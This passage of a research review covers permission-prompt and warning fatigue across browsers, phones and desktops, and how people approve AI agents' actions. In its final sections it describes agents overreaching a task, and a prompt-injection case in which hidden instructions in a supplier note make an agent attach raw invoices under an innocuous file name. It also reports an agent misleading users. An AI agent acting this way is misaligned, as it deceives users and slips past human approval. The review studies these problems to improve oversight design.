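With the ordinary dialog, people were almost as willing to install software from the fake publisher as from the real one. Nobody saw the dialog twice, so this doesn't show that attention declines with repetition, although the workers had presumably clicked through many similar dialogs at home. Some people noticed the misspelt name and installed the fake software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

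The yellow highlight worked about as well as the swipe and type designs when people first saw it, but hardly better than the ordinary dialog after repetition. A test that showed people a dialog only once would not have revealed this. Swiping and typing still helped most people notice the change after repetition. The evidence for swiping is weaker in the installation experiment, where its improvement over the ordinary dialog wasn't statistically significant.

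Everyone in the repetition experiment had already seen many dialogs, so the experiment couldn't show how much attention they had lost. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues measured this loss in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). According to Busse and colleagues, they showed different groups of online workers 1, 3 or 20 dialogs, or 150 seconds of them, before the text changed. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was one third as high after heavy repetition as after light repetition. There was no such decline when people had to swipe or type.

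These designs slow people down, even when the request is harmless. Workers needed a median of 37 seconds for their first swipe, including the instructions, but soon took under five. Swiping still added three to four seconds to each dialog, which would come to 10 to 13 minutes a day for a developer who answers 200 prompts. Typing took longer and, in the 2014 experiment, didn't get faster with practice, so the researchers recommended swiping. They had suggested typing for decisions where a mistake would be particularly serious.

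Another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a cruder option, making people wait. An online game asked for permission to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. With an animated highlight and a five-second wait, 27% granted access to all files and 36% allowed the cookie. With a ten-second wait, the figures fell to 19% and 24%. The drop in both suggests that the extra delay annoyed people more than it informed them. Each of these groups had fewer than 40 people, so the exact differences are uncertain.

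The repetition experiments resemble an agent's prompts in that the dialog stays the same while its decisive text changes. But the text that workers learned to ignore was useless until it changed. The command in an agent's prompt shows the developer what the agent is doing every time, so developers have more reason to keep reading it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also point out that workers who found swiping or typing tiresome may have tried the "no" button sooner for that reason, which would exaggerate the benefit of requiring those actions.

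### When mistakes have a cost

People may be careless in experiments because they feel safe there. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Schechter and others, in which participants did a banking task while the signs of danger became increasingly alarming. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. Experiments with imaginary stakes could therefore make people look considerably more careless than they are.

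Busse and colleagues studied repeated warnings with money at stake, but first they replicated the 2014 experiment with its original software, using the ordinary dialog and the swipe design. They again found that repetition and design both affected people's answers. They also found that the software excluded anyone who was inactive for 30 seconds, which was barely enough time to read the first dialog carefully, so they removed the limit.

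The main experiment had 1,236 participants, who earned a small bonus each time they clicked through a harmless warning. The bonus stood in for the website or program that people get in daily life when they click through. Participants earned nothing for heeding a harmless warning, and they lost their whole accumulated bonus if they clicked through one they should have heeded. The researchers paid everyone the maximum afterwards, but participants didn't know this while deciding.

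Participants made significantly fewer wrong choices when money was at stake, and larger payments had a stronger effect than small ones. This fits the cost rule based on Herley's work. A first loss also made people more careful, but the effect was small and may not have lasted long. Participants still became habituated when money was at stake.

Answering dialogs was the participants' main task in this experiment and in the earlier ones with repeated "yes" clicks. In ordinary life, a warning interrupts some other task, which probably makes it harder to answer well. According to The Register (2016), *More Harm Than Good?*, an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, found that people deeply engaged in a task ignore messages that interrupt them. The researchers recommended showing messages at natural breaks, such as just after someone finishes watching a video. An agent's request arrives whenever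 the agent reaches a step that needs approval, even if the developer is busy.

### When harmless notifications resemble warnings

Most dialogs that people dismiss have nothing to do with security. If habituation to these carries over to security warnings, people could pay little attention to a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this with 600 online workers, who classified pictures of Batman as photographs or drawings. The workers had ten seconds for each picture and believed that every wrong answer would cost them five cents.

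After each picture, a notification that looked like Firefox's small location-permission panel reported the worker's score, and the worker had to click to continue. For half of the workers, a security message replaced the score after the first picture, before they had seen any score notifications. For the other half, it appeared after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14. Each worker saw one of four Firefox messages or, as a control, a picture of a yellow duck. To make the danger seem real, workers were told that the pictures came from random websites outside the researchers' control, and many believed it.

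The researchers report odds ratios, from which the following percentages can be worked out:

| Security message | Similar to the score notification? | Accepted with no earlier notifications | Accepted after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Very | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% |

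Fourteen harmless notifications nearly doubled the share of people who accepted the location request. The increase for the browser extension is less certain because it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that acceptance can't fall. Among workers shown a message late, those who got the extension message were much more likely to say afterwards that they hadn't noticed it than those who got either of the two dissimilar messages.

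Workers also moved the mouse faster over the late security messages, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less attention. General tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because workers reacted no faster to the duck after the fifteenth picture than after the first. The researchers concede that workers may have become more absorbed in the task or learned where to click. The duck result doesn't rule out such learning, because knowing where to click would help with messages laid out like the score notification but not with a duck.

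The evidence that visual similarity causes the effect is also weaker than the table suggests. The four messages differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked, and people may consider saving an unknown program riskier than sharing their location, however often they have clicked "continue". Few people agreed to save the program, so a modest change in the agreement rate would have been hard to detect. Reaction times for that message fell by about half a second over the 14 notifications. The researchers describe this decline as no different from zero, although their figures give it a p-value of 0.021. A stronger test would show the same request in two designs.

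Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) have since published a larger study, *The Fog of Warnings*, a journal article with almost the same title. They report two field experiments and one fMRI experiment, and again find that habituation transfers from everyday notifications to security warnings. Designers can reduce the transfer by making warnings look different or by having users respond to them differently. They argue that the transfer can happen even when people consciously know the difference between a warning and a notification.

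The 2019 paper cites earlier experiments by Amer and Maris, which found that people habituated to an error message in one context were also habituated to an identical-looking message in another. This suggests that a familiar kind of prompt won't regain a person's attention just because it appears in a different program.

Coding agents are close to the worst case for this kind of transfer, because their prompts for routine and destructive commands usually look alike. A prompt for deleting files could instead look different or require the developer to type the folder's name, but only if the software recognises the dangerous request before displaying the prompt. It could recognise a plain deletion command, but `python3 setup.py` would still look routine, whatever the script does.

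## Field records of browser, phone and desktop prompts

People in laboratory studies know they are being studied, and most of the dangers they face are staged. Browser makers have also recorded how people answer real prompts while trying to do something else. These records, along with smaller studies of phones and desktop computers, show that people accept some dialogs almost without looking, but most turn back when a browser warns that a site is dangerous.

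### Dialogs that people accept without reading

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed a consent request to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They tested twelve versions of the dialog, varying three features. Fewer people agreed when the request was polite, contrary to what findings in social psychology had suggested. Fewer also agreed when the buttons made clear that they had a choice. People agreed more readily the more the dialog looked like an end-user licence agreement, the legal text people must accept to install many programs.

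Böhme and Köpsell distinguished considered answers from automatic ones by how long people took and whether they opened the online help. They conclude that people have presumably grown so used to licence agreements that they blindly accept whatever resembles one. This agrees with the laboratory finding that habituation carries over between dialogs that look alike. However, they compared versions of a dialog and didn't compare people who had seen many licence agreements with people who had seen few. People may also accept a dialog more often when it looks compulsory because they think they can't refuse.

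The User Account Control prompt in Windows is closer to an agent's approval prompt. Since Windows Vista, it has interrupted users when a program needs administrator rights, which would let the program change the whole system. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) observed and interviewed 45 people about it. All 45 used administrator accounts, and 91% did not know the benefits of an account with fewer rights or the risks of one with more. 69% did not use User Account Control correctly. In another report from the same year, Motiee and colleagues write that most participants did not understand the prompts or consider them carefully. These findings are evidence that the prompts protected users poorly, but not that users had permission fatigue.

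Early Android phones showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied whether people read the list, using an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study. According to slides by one of the researchers, Egelman (2012), 17.5% of survey respondents said they looked at permissions. In the laboratory, 17% of participants looked at them while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed.

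Repetition may have taught people to skip the list, since the average app requested four permissions. They also had little reason to read it, because Android did not let them refuse individual permissions without giving up the app. Rational neglect therefore explains the behavior at least as well as habituation does.

### Warnings that most people heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million browser warnings, most of them from May and June 2013. The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics with Google or Mozilla. Each warning filled the whole page and discouraged the user from continuing, but the user could bypass it.

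The table shows how often people clicked through three kinds of browser warning to reach the site. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that trick people into giving away passwords. Certificate warnings mean the browser can't confirm a site's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has made a mistake.

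| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore did not click through five of the six warnings. Laboratory studies had suggested much higher click-through rates. In two studies of a slightly older version of Firefox's certificate warning, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through. In one of them, 46% said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

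People saw these warnings rarely, which may help explain why they paid attention. In about a month, Chrome recorded 16.7 million certificate warnings on 4.5 million installations, an average of fewer than four per installation. A developer who runs an agent in Manual mode may answer that many prompts in a few minutes, so we can't infer from the browser figures how people respond to their hundredth prompt of the day.

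Akhawe and Felt did find one pattern that they attribute to fatigue. Chrome's certificate warning named the error, and people clicked through the most common one more often and more quickly:

| Error | Share of certificate warnings | Clicked through | Time within which users decided on about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Certificate belongs to another name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
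| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

But these are differences between errors, and the same people may not have seen all three. Akhawe and Felt suggest another explanation. A site whose certificate comes from an untrusted issuer causes a warning on every visit, so its regular users expect the warning. An expired certificate is more surprising because it often appears on a site that worked the day before. Someone who clicks quickly through a warning they have seen on the same site for months may simply recognise it.

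They also considered whether untrusted issuers were more common on unimportant sites, where people might care less. They doubted this because Firefox users confirmed exceptions at similar rates for all types of error. This evidence is fairly weak, since it covers only people who had already started to bypass the warning.

Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. On Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. On Chrome, the figures were 31.0% and 17.9%. Linux offers no special protection against phishing, so lower risk can hardly justify the difference. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, and Akhawe and Felt did not measure skill directly. Many people who supervise coding agents are technically skilled, but these figures give no reason to assume that they will refuse dangerous requests more often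 than other people would.

### Why a click can't reveal a mistake

Suppose Chrome records that a user clicked through a certificate warning after 1.5 seconds. The user might be an employee opening an internal company site that has never had a proper certificate, or someone in a café where a thief is intercepting the connection. The record would look the same in both cases because it leaves out the site and the circumstances for privacy reasons. The browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a faulty setup, which is why it prompts the user.

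Leaving the page after a warning does not prove that the user made a good decision. They may have abandoned a harmless site they needed, or opened it in another browser. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) gives the example of someone who sees a warning, is distracted by her dog, and later returns and clicks through. The browser would count the first warning as a success.

Malware and phishing warnings are easier to judge. Both browsers take them from Google's list of dangerous sites, and Akhawe and Felt consider its error rate low enough to ignore. People who click through these warnings nearly always expose themselves to danger, so the ideal click-through rate is close to zero. The danger may come from only part of a page, however. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a listed domain, Chrome showed a full warning, while Firefox silently blocked the advertisement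 and showed the site. Akhawe and Felt think this is why Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied from 11% to 25% between weeks.

Nobody knows the right rate for certificate warnings. Weinberger and Felt, like Herley, believe that false alarms are much more common than attacks, but they had no measure of how common attacks are. So researchers can't calculate a hit rate from these records.

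The 2013 data can't show a decline within individuals either. Akhawe and Felt could not follow individual users in Mozilla's data. They could in Google's, but most of those users had seen too few warnings to support any conclusion about them.

### A redesign that changed behaviour but not understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*). It wanted people to understand the danger or, if that failed, at least to leave the site. Google shortened the text, removed technical terms and gave specific examples of what an attacker might steal. It also made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

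Short online surveys, with 7,537 responses in total, tested how well people understood Chrome's new warning text compared with the text of four existing warnings. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, up from 38% with Chrome's old text. The question had only two possible answers, so 49% was no better than guessing. Another question asked what information a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning at a bank's website. Only 18% chose the bank statements, the same as with the old text. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their computer.

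People reasonably rated an attack as more likely when someone was paying bills online than when someone was watching films, whichever text they saw. Banks rarely make mistakes with their certificates, so a warning on a bank's site deserves more concern.

The researchers then tested the warning on a small share of people who used early versions of Chrome. Of those who saw the old warning, 30.9% left. The new text had slightly improved understanding, but in the old design it raised the share who left only to 32.1%. Combining it with the new design, which changed the button colours and hid a link, raised the share to 58.3%.

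The effect lasted for months. When Chrome released the design to everyone in August 2014, the share who left rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% around the end of the year. But most people saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to the design. Participants saw far more warnings in the laboratory experiments where new designs lost some of their effect.

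It is unclear how much the hidden link contributed. Akhawe and Felt had doubted that extra clicks deter people. People bypassed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one. But the browsers also differed in other ways. Felt and colleagues cite tests in which extra steps increased the share of people who left by 2% to 15%. For *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners they saw. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design didn't push them to. Of the manipulative designs, hiding the other options behind an additional click had the strongest effect.

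Chrome's approach would be hard to apply to an agent's prompts. Google wanted people to heed every certificate warning, including the false alarms, so it could push everyone towards leaving the site. An agent whose prompts pushed everyone towards refusal would stop doing useful work. Developers need help telling safe requests from dangerous ones, and Chrome's new warning was hardly better than the old one at helping users make that kind of distinction.

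### How long an exception should last

Even after the redesign, Chrome users heeded warnings less often than Firefox users. Felt and colleagues had also briefly shown Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, and 44% of them left, compared with nearly 70% of Firefox users. Part of the reason was probably that Firefox stored an exception permanently by default, while Chrome, in 2013, asked again each time.

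Akhawe and Felt use an example to show how much click-through rates depend on how often a browser repeats a warning. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning and visits a second site nine times despite its warning. Firefox warns them once about each site, so they click through one of two warnings, a rate of 50%. Chrome repeats the second site's warning on every visit, so the same behaviour gives nine click-throughs out of ten warnings, a rate of 90%.

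Weinberger and Felt tested this in Chrome, which by then remembered an exception until the browser restarted. They randomly assigned users to that rule or to one of five longer periods. They let the experiment run for three months so that even the longest exceptions could expire, then recorded 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. They measured the share of warnings that people heeded and what they call regret, which is when someone makes an exception, sees the same warning again after the exception expires, and this time leaves.

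| Chrome remembered an exception for | Warnings heeded | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Remembering decisions for longer increased the share of heeded warnings by up to 19 percentage points, almost as much as the full redesign had. But people didn't necessarily become more careful. In the session group, people heeded 564 of every 1,000 warnings and clicked through the other 436. If the one-week rule only removed 194 of the warnings they clicked through, all on sites they had already accepted, the share heeded would rise to 70% without anyone behaving differently. Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer false alarms will make people trust the remaining warnings more, but we can't tell from these rates whether that happened, because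 removing repeat warnings would also raise them.

When Chrome asked again after three months, users decided differently about one time in four. If the first decision was a mistake, the lasting permission had left the user exposed for all that time. This regret rate is only a rough guide to mistakes, since someone may leave because they no longer need the site. Frequent visitors also affect the comparison, because a person who opens the same faulty site every day and always continues adds many unregretted decisions to the session group but very few to the three-month group.

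Weinberger and Felt chose one week because they would accept an increase in regret of up to five percentage points. Chrome adopted the rule in September 2015. People heeded 72% of 9.3 million warnings after the release, and the regret rate was 18%.

Chrome also limited each exception to the error the user had accepted, by storing the site's name with a fingerprint of the faulty certificate. If the site later presented a valid certificate, Chrome deleted the exception, so someone who had clicked through a warning on a dangerous network would be warned again if the attacker returned. A standing rule for `npm test` has no such safeguard and still applies after the tests have changed.

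Few people knew how long Chrome would remember their answer to a warning. In an online survey several months after the change, 49% of Australian respondents and 60% of American respondents said they didn't know. Slightly more than half in each country wanted their answer to last only while they were using the site. But when Firefox offered a choice, users usually kept the default, a permanent exception. Akhawe and Felt found that users unticked the box for it 21% of the times they saw it, even though this meant the warning would return.

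### Requests that nobody sees

Phone apps request access to data far more often than browsers show warnings. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), 36 people used modified Android phones as their own for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests for protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters of the requests came when the person had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. While one participant was playing Solitaire, Spotify scanned in the background for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location.

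Most requests concerned routine matters, such as whether the phone was online. An earlier proposal had recommended asking users about only twelve permissions, which mainly covered location, browsing history, calls and text messages. But apps obtained this kind of sensitive data 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds, so asking every time would have been unworkable even for those twelve.

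The alternative is to ask the user when an app first requests a type of data and then remember the answer. Apple's iPhones already did this, and Android was about to adopt it. Wijesekera and colleagues object that the first request may not resemble later ones. Someone might let an app see their location while they are using it, then be surprised that it keeps checking when they aren't. A similar problem arose with Claude Cowork when its permission to delete files outlasted the task the user had granted it for.

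At the end of the week, participants reviewed 423 sensitive requests that apps had made, each with a screenshot of what they had been doing at the time. They said they would have blocked 35% of the requests, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. For about half of the requests they would have blocked, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. For about a third, they considered the data too private. They tended to allow requests they had expected.

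These answers suggest that people can make distinctions when they see the context and have time to think. But refusing had no consequences for them, because the requests had already happened. In an earlier experiment that Wijesekera and colleagues mention, software that withheld data from apps or supplied fake data broke a third of the apps tested. A person who wants an app to work might therefore approve a request that they would reject in a survey. The phones also didn't display a prompt for each request, so the study can't show how quickly people would have tired of answering.

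### Quieter prompts

Chrome users see many unwanted requests to send notifications, and they grant few of them. Websites must ask permission before showing notifications, such as news or advertisements, on a user's screen. In March 2020, these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021), in *“Shhh...be quiet!”*, examined more than 800 million responses from over 300 million installations and found that users granted only 10% of the requests on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones.

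Frequent prompts don't always lead people to say yes. Users can still read a page after refusing its notifications, so they lose almost nothing, but they usually lose more by refusing an agent's command.

The way a prompt interrupts people also affects their answers. On a desktop computer, people could keep reading while the request stayed on the screen, and the average user denied 15% of requests and ignored 36%. On Android, they had to respond before they could continue, and the average user denied 54% and ignored 3%. The sites and the users' habits differ between phones and computers, so the interruption may not explain the whole difference. Still, people on Android may often have denied requests that they would have ignored on a desktop. Records of an agent that waits for an answer may likewise contain many approvals from people who would have ignored the prompt if they could.

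Google designed a quieter prompt, which showed a crossed-out bell and left notifications blocked unless the user clicked on it. In a first test, Google showed the quieter designs for every notification request to some users of a trial version of Chrome. The share of requests granted fell by at least 79%, so many people who would have said yes evidently missed the request or didn't bother to open it. Google therefore decided to show the quiet prompt only if the user had denied three requests in a row within 28 days, if most other people denied requests from the same site, or if the user had switched it on in the settings.

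In March 2020, Bilogrevic and colleagues compared this system with the ordinary prompt in an experiment with more than 40 million installations. The table gives the average rates per user. The quiet group still saw ordinary prompts whenever none of the three conditions applied.

| | Desktop, ordinary | Desktop, with quiet prompts | Android, ordinary | Android, with quiet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
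| Granted | 10.0% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Denied | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

On Android, many people who would have denied a request could now ignore it, and the share granted fell by only one percentage point. This is good evidence that software can remove many unwanted decisions while most people who want notifications still get them. It doesn't show that people answered the remaining prompts more carefully. Bilogrevic and colleagues treated denied and ignored requests as signs of annoyance, but they did not ask users what they wanted.

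*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine-learning model that runs on the user's device and determines when to quiet permission prompts. It also reports a survey of about 13,100 people on their attitudes to the model.

Agents could use a quiet prompt only for actions the task doesn't require, because otherwise the agent would have to stop until the user noticed the request. Chrome's method also depends on many people answering requests from the same sites. Its first lists of unwelcome sites had about 500 entries for desktop and 2,000 for Android, and Google added a site only if it had at least 1,000 recorded prompts in four weeks. A company that makes coding agents might gather as many answers about `npm test`, but not about a script that exists in only one developer's project.

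## Controlled experiments on approving an AI agent's actions

In controlled experiments, researchers script an agent's requests, so they know in advance which ones go beyond the task and can count how many of those requests participants refuse. Browser records, by contrast, seldom show which clicks were mistakes. Nearly all of these experiments date from 2026. Participants can often recognize requests that go beyond the task, but they still approve many of them, even when they see few prompts.

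### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three permission systems in a study of 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each participant spent about 11 minutes supervising an imaginary assistant through one day, as it sorted email and appointments, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

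Before the day began, participants answered eight questions about whether an assistant should do something automatically, ask first, or never do it. The questions covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Participants then used one of the three systems.

Under per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions. Under automated review, a language model had already decided whether each action could run or needed the user's approval. It let eight required actions run and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that were overreach. Under standing rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories before the assistant started. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

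| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Overreach requests approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions under per-action approval and 96.9% under automated review. Completion was also high under standing rules, so the rules did not simply replace one kind of error with another.

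People who wrote rules saw about 40% fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but blocked less overreach. Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for the action and the order of presentation. Rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The results did not support either of Yan's predictions, that rules would save time compared with per-action approval and that they would match people's stated preferences better than automated review.

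Automated review did well here partly because the model referred every overreach action to the user. If it had let some of them run, participants would have had no chance to refuse them.

### Telling overreach from the task

People who were asked to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreach requests and only 6% of the required ones, so they were not just approving requests without reading them. Treating the group as a single reviewer gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary installation dialog that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested.

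The conditions were favourable, though, because each prompt described the action in plain words and gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Users learn nearly everything they need to know from "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" but very little from `python3 setup.py`. Overreach was also common, occurring in seven of the 18 requests.

Participants approved some kinds of overreach far more often than others:

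| Overreach request | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
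| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, though the user hadn't asked for it. That is hard to call a failure of attention, because many travellers would be glad of the call. Excluding the call, the approval rate falls from 40% to 32% under per-action approval and from 67% to 61% among people who wrote rules.

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the other six. Yan defines overreach by what the task required, not by what the participant wanted. Someone who reads a prompt about travel insurance and decides that $12 is a fair price has extended the task, which is a legitimate use of a prompt. So some of these approvals were probably deliberate.

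The eight questions at the start help separate the two cases. Participants in the rules group were prompted about 56 overreach requests because their rule was "ask", even though they had earlier answered "never" to a similar example. They approved 24 of these requests. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but an approval that contradicts an answer from a few minutes earlier is harder to explain as a settled preference.

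### Why the people who wrote rules blocked less

The rules themselves let little overreach through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions across the group. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. In 66 of the 140 cases, participants had given different answers to the two examples from the same category, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't know what the assistant would try later, so keeping the decision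 open may have seemed prudent.

The reason they then approved so much is less clear. Comparing answers to prompts is unfair, because people with the firmest objections had written "never" and so received no prompt. But this explains only part of the gap. Suppose the participants had seen prompts for all 245 actions, refused the 31 their rules blocked and approved the 15 their rules allowed. They would have approved 60%, still far above the 40% under per-action approval.

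Haste does not explain it either. Excluding time spent writing rules, this group took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with about eight under per-action approval, although the mix of actions differed.

Permission fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since these participants had seen fewer prompts. More than half of their prompts concerned overreach, compared with 39% under per-action approval, so by the theory of rare targets they should have been more willing to refuse. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already taken precautions, or a prompt that followed their own rule made the assistant seem trustworthy. Yan didn't collect participants' reasons and says the study can't identify the cause. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

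Another weakness is how participants were assigned. Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, then recruited more only for the standing-rules group because it was small. Among the randomly assigned participants, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the per-action group, so the later recruits didn't create the result. However, this comparison includes only 16 people who wrote rules, against 34 and 44 in the other groups. Random assignment with equal chances would rarely produce such an uneven split. Yan counted only complete submissions, so the split may be uneven because more people abandoned the version with the extra step, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

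The three systems also differed in several ways, including when people decided and how much one decision covered, so the experiment compares whole designs and can't show that writing rules makes people less careful.

Rules by category could protect people less in practice than they did in the experiment, where Yan had checked in advance which category each action belonged to. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 real tools into categories of this kind, and a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

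Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

### What the prompt shows

An approval request doesn't always show that an agent is overreaching. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. Because the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, a user who reads the whole request could still approve it.

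*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used this example and others like it to test how much a prompt should show. Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each saw one of four prompt designs and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The d′ values are again calculated as if each group were a single reviewer.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Discrimination (d′) | Median time |
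|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

In the last design, the prompt linked the relevant steps and stated that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, but left the user to decide whether that broke the instruction. People who saw more information refused more requests of every kind, but unsafe approvals fell much faster than harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The further gain from organising them was uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 points and a 95% credible interval that included zero. Neither of the two fullest designs was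 reliable when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved seven of 30 such requests with each.

The extra information in the last design added 17 seconds to the median decision compared with the short description, or 56 minutes a day for a developer who answers 200 prompts daily. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which made reading worthwhile. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people still caught the same share, the longer prompt would save time overall only if the average mistake wasted more than about 15 hours. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

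A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of an agent that operates a web browser. In the last study, participants found errors faster with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Those who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

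A higher refusal rate can mislead in a similar way. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate their visitors, for example into buying something extra. It found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they did the task themselves. But they reported noticing slightly fewer of the manipulative designs. They were safer largely because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, which left the task unfinished.

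All of this assumes that the prompt is truthful. In an experiment with 303 people by Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026), only 8.6% noticed when a compromised agent was misleading them.

### When to ask

Asking at better moments can also reduce the burden. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated the choice of moments as a problem of minimising time. Users spend too long confirming if an agent stops after every step, but if it stops only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the user has to search the whole record to find it.

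Eight people in a preliminary study mostly dealt with mistakes in the same way. They looked at the result, searched for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work. Zhou and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let i be the last step the user has confirmed and j the next step after which the agent might stop. The expected time to finish the task is then, in simplified notation,

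T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [D + F + A + R(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the work, D is the time to find the wrong step, F is the time to explain the correction, and A is the time to redo the work. R is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step, and the sum covers every step from i + 1 to j. A program works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the stopping points with the lowest total expected time.

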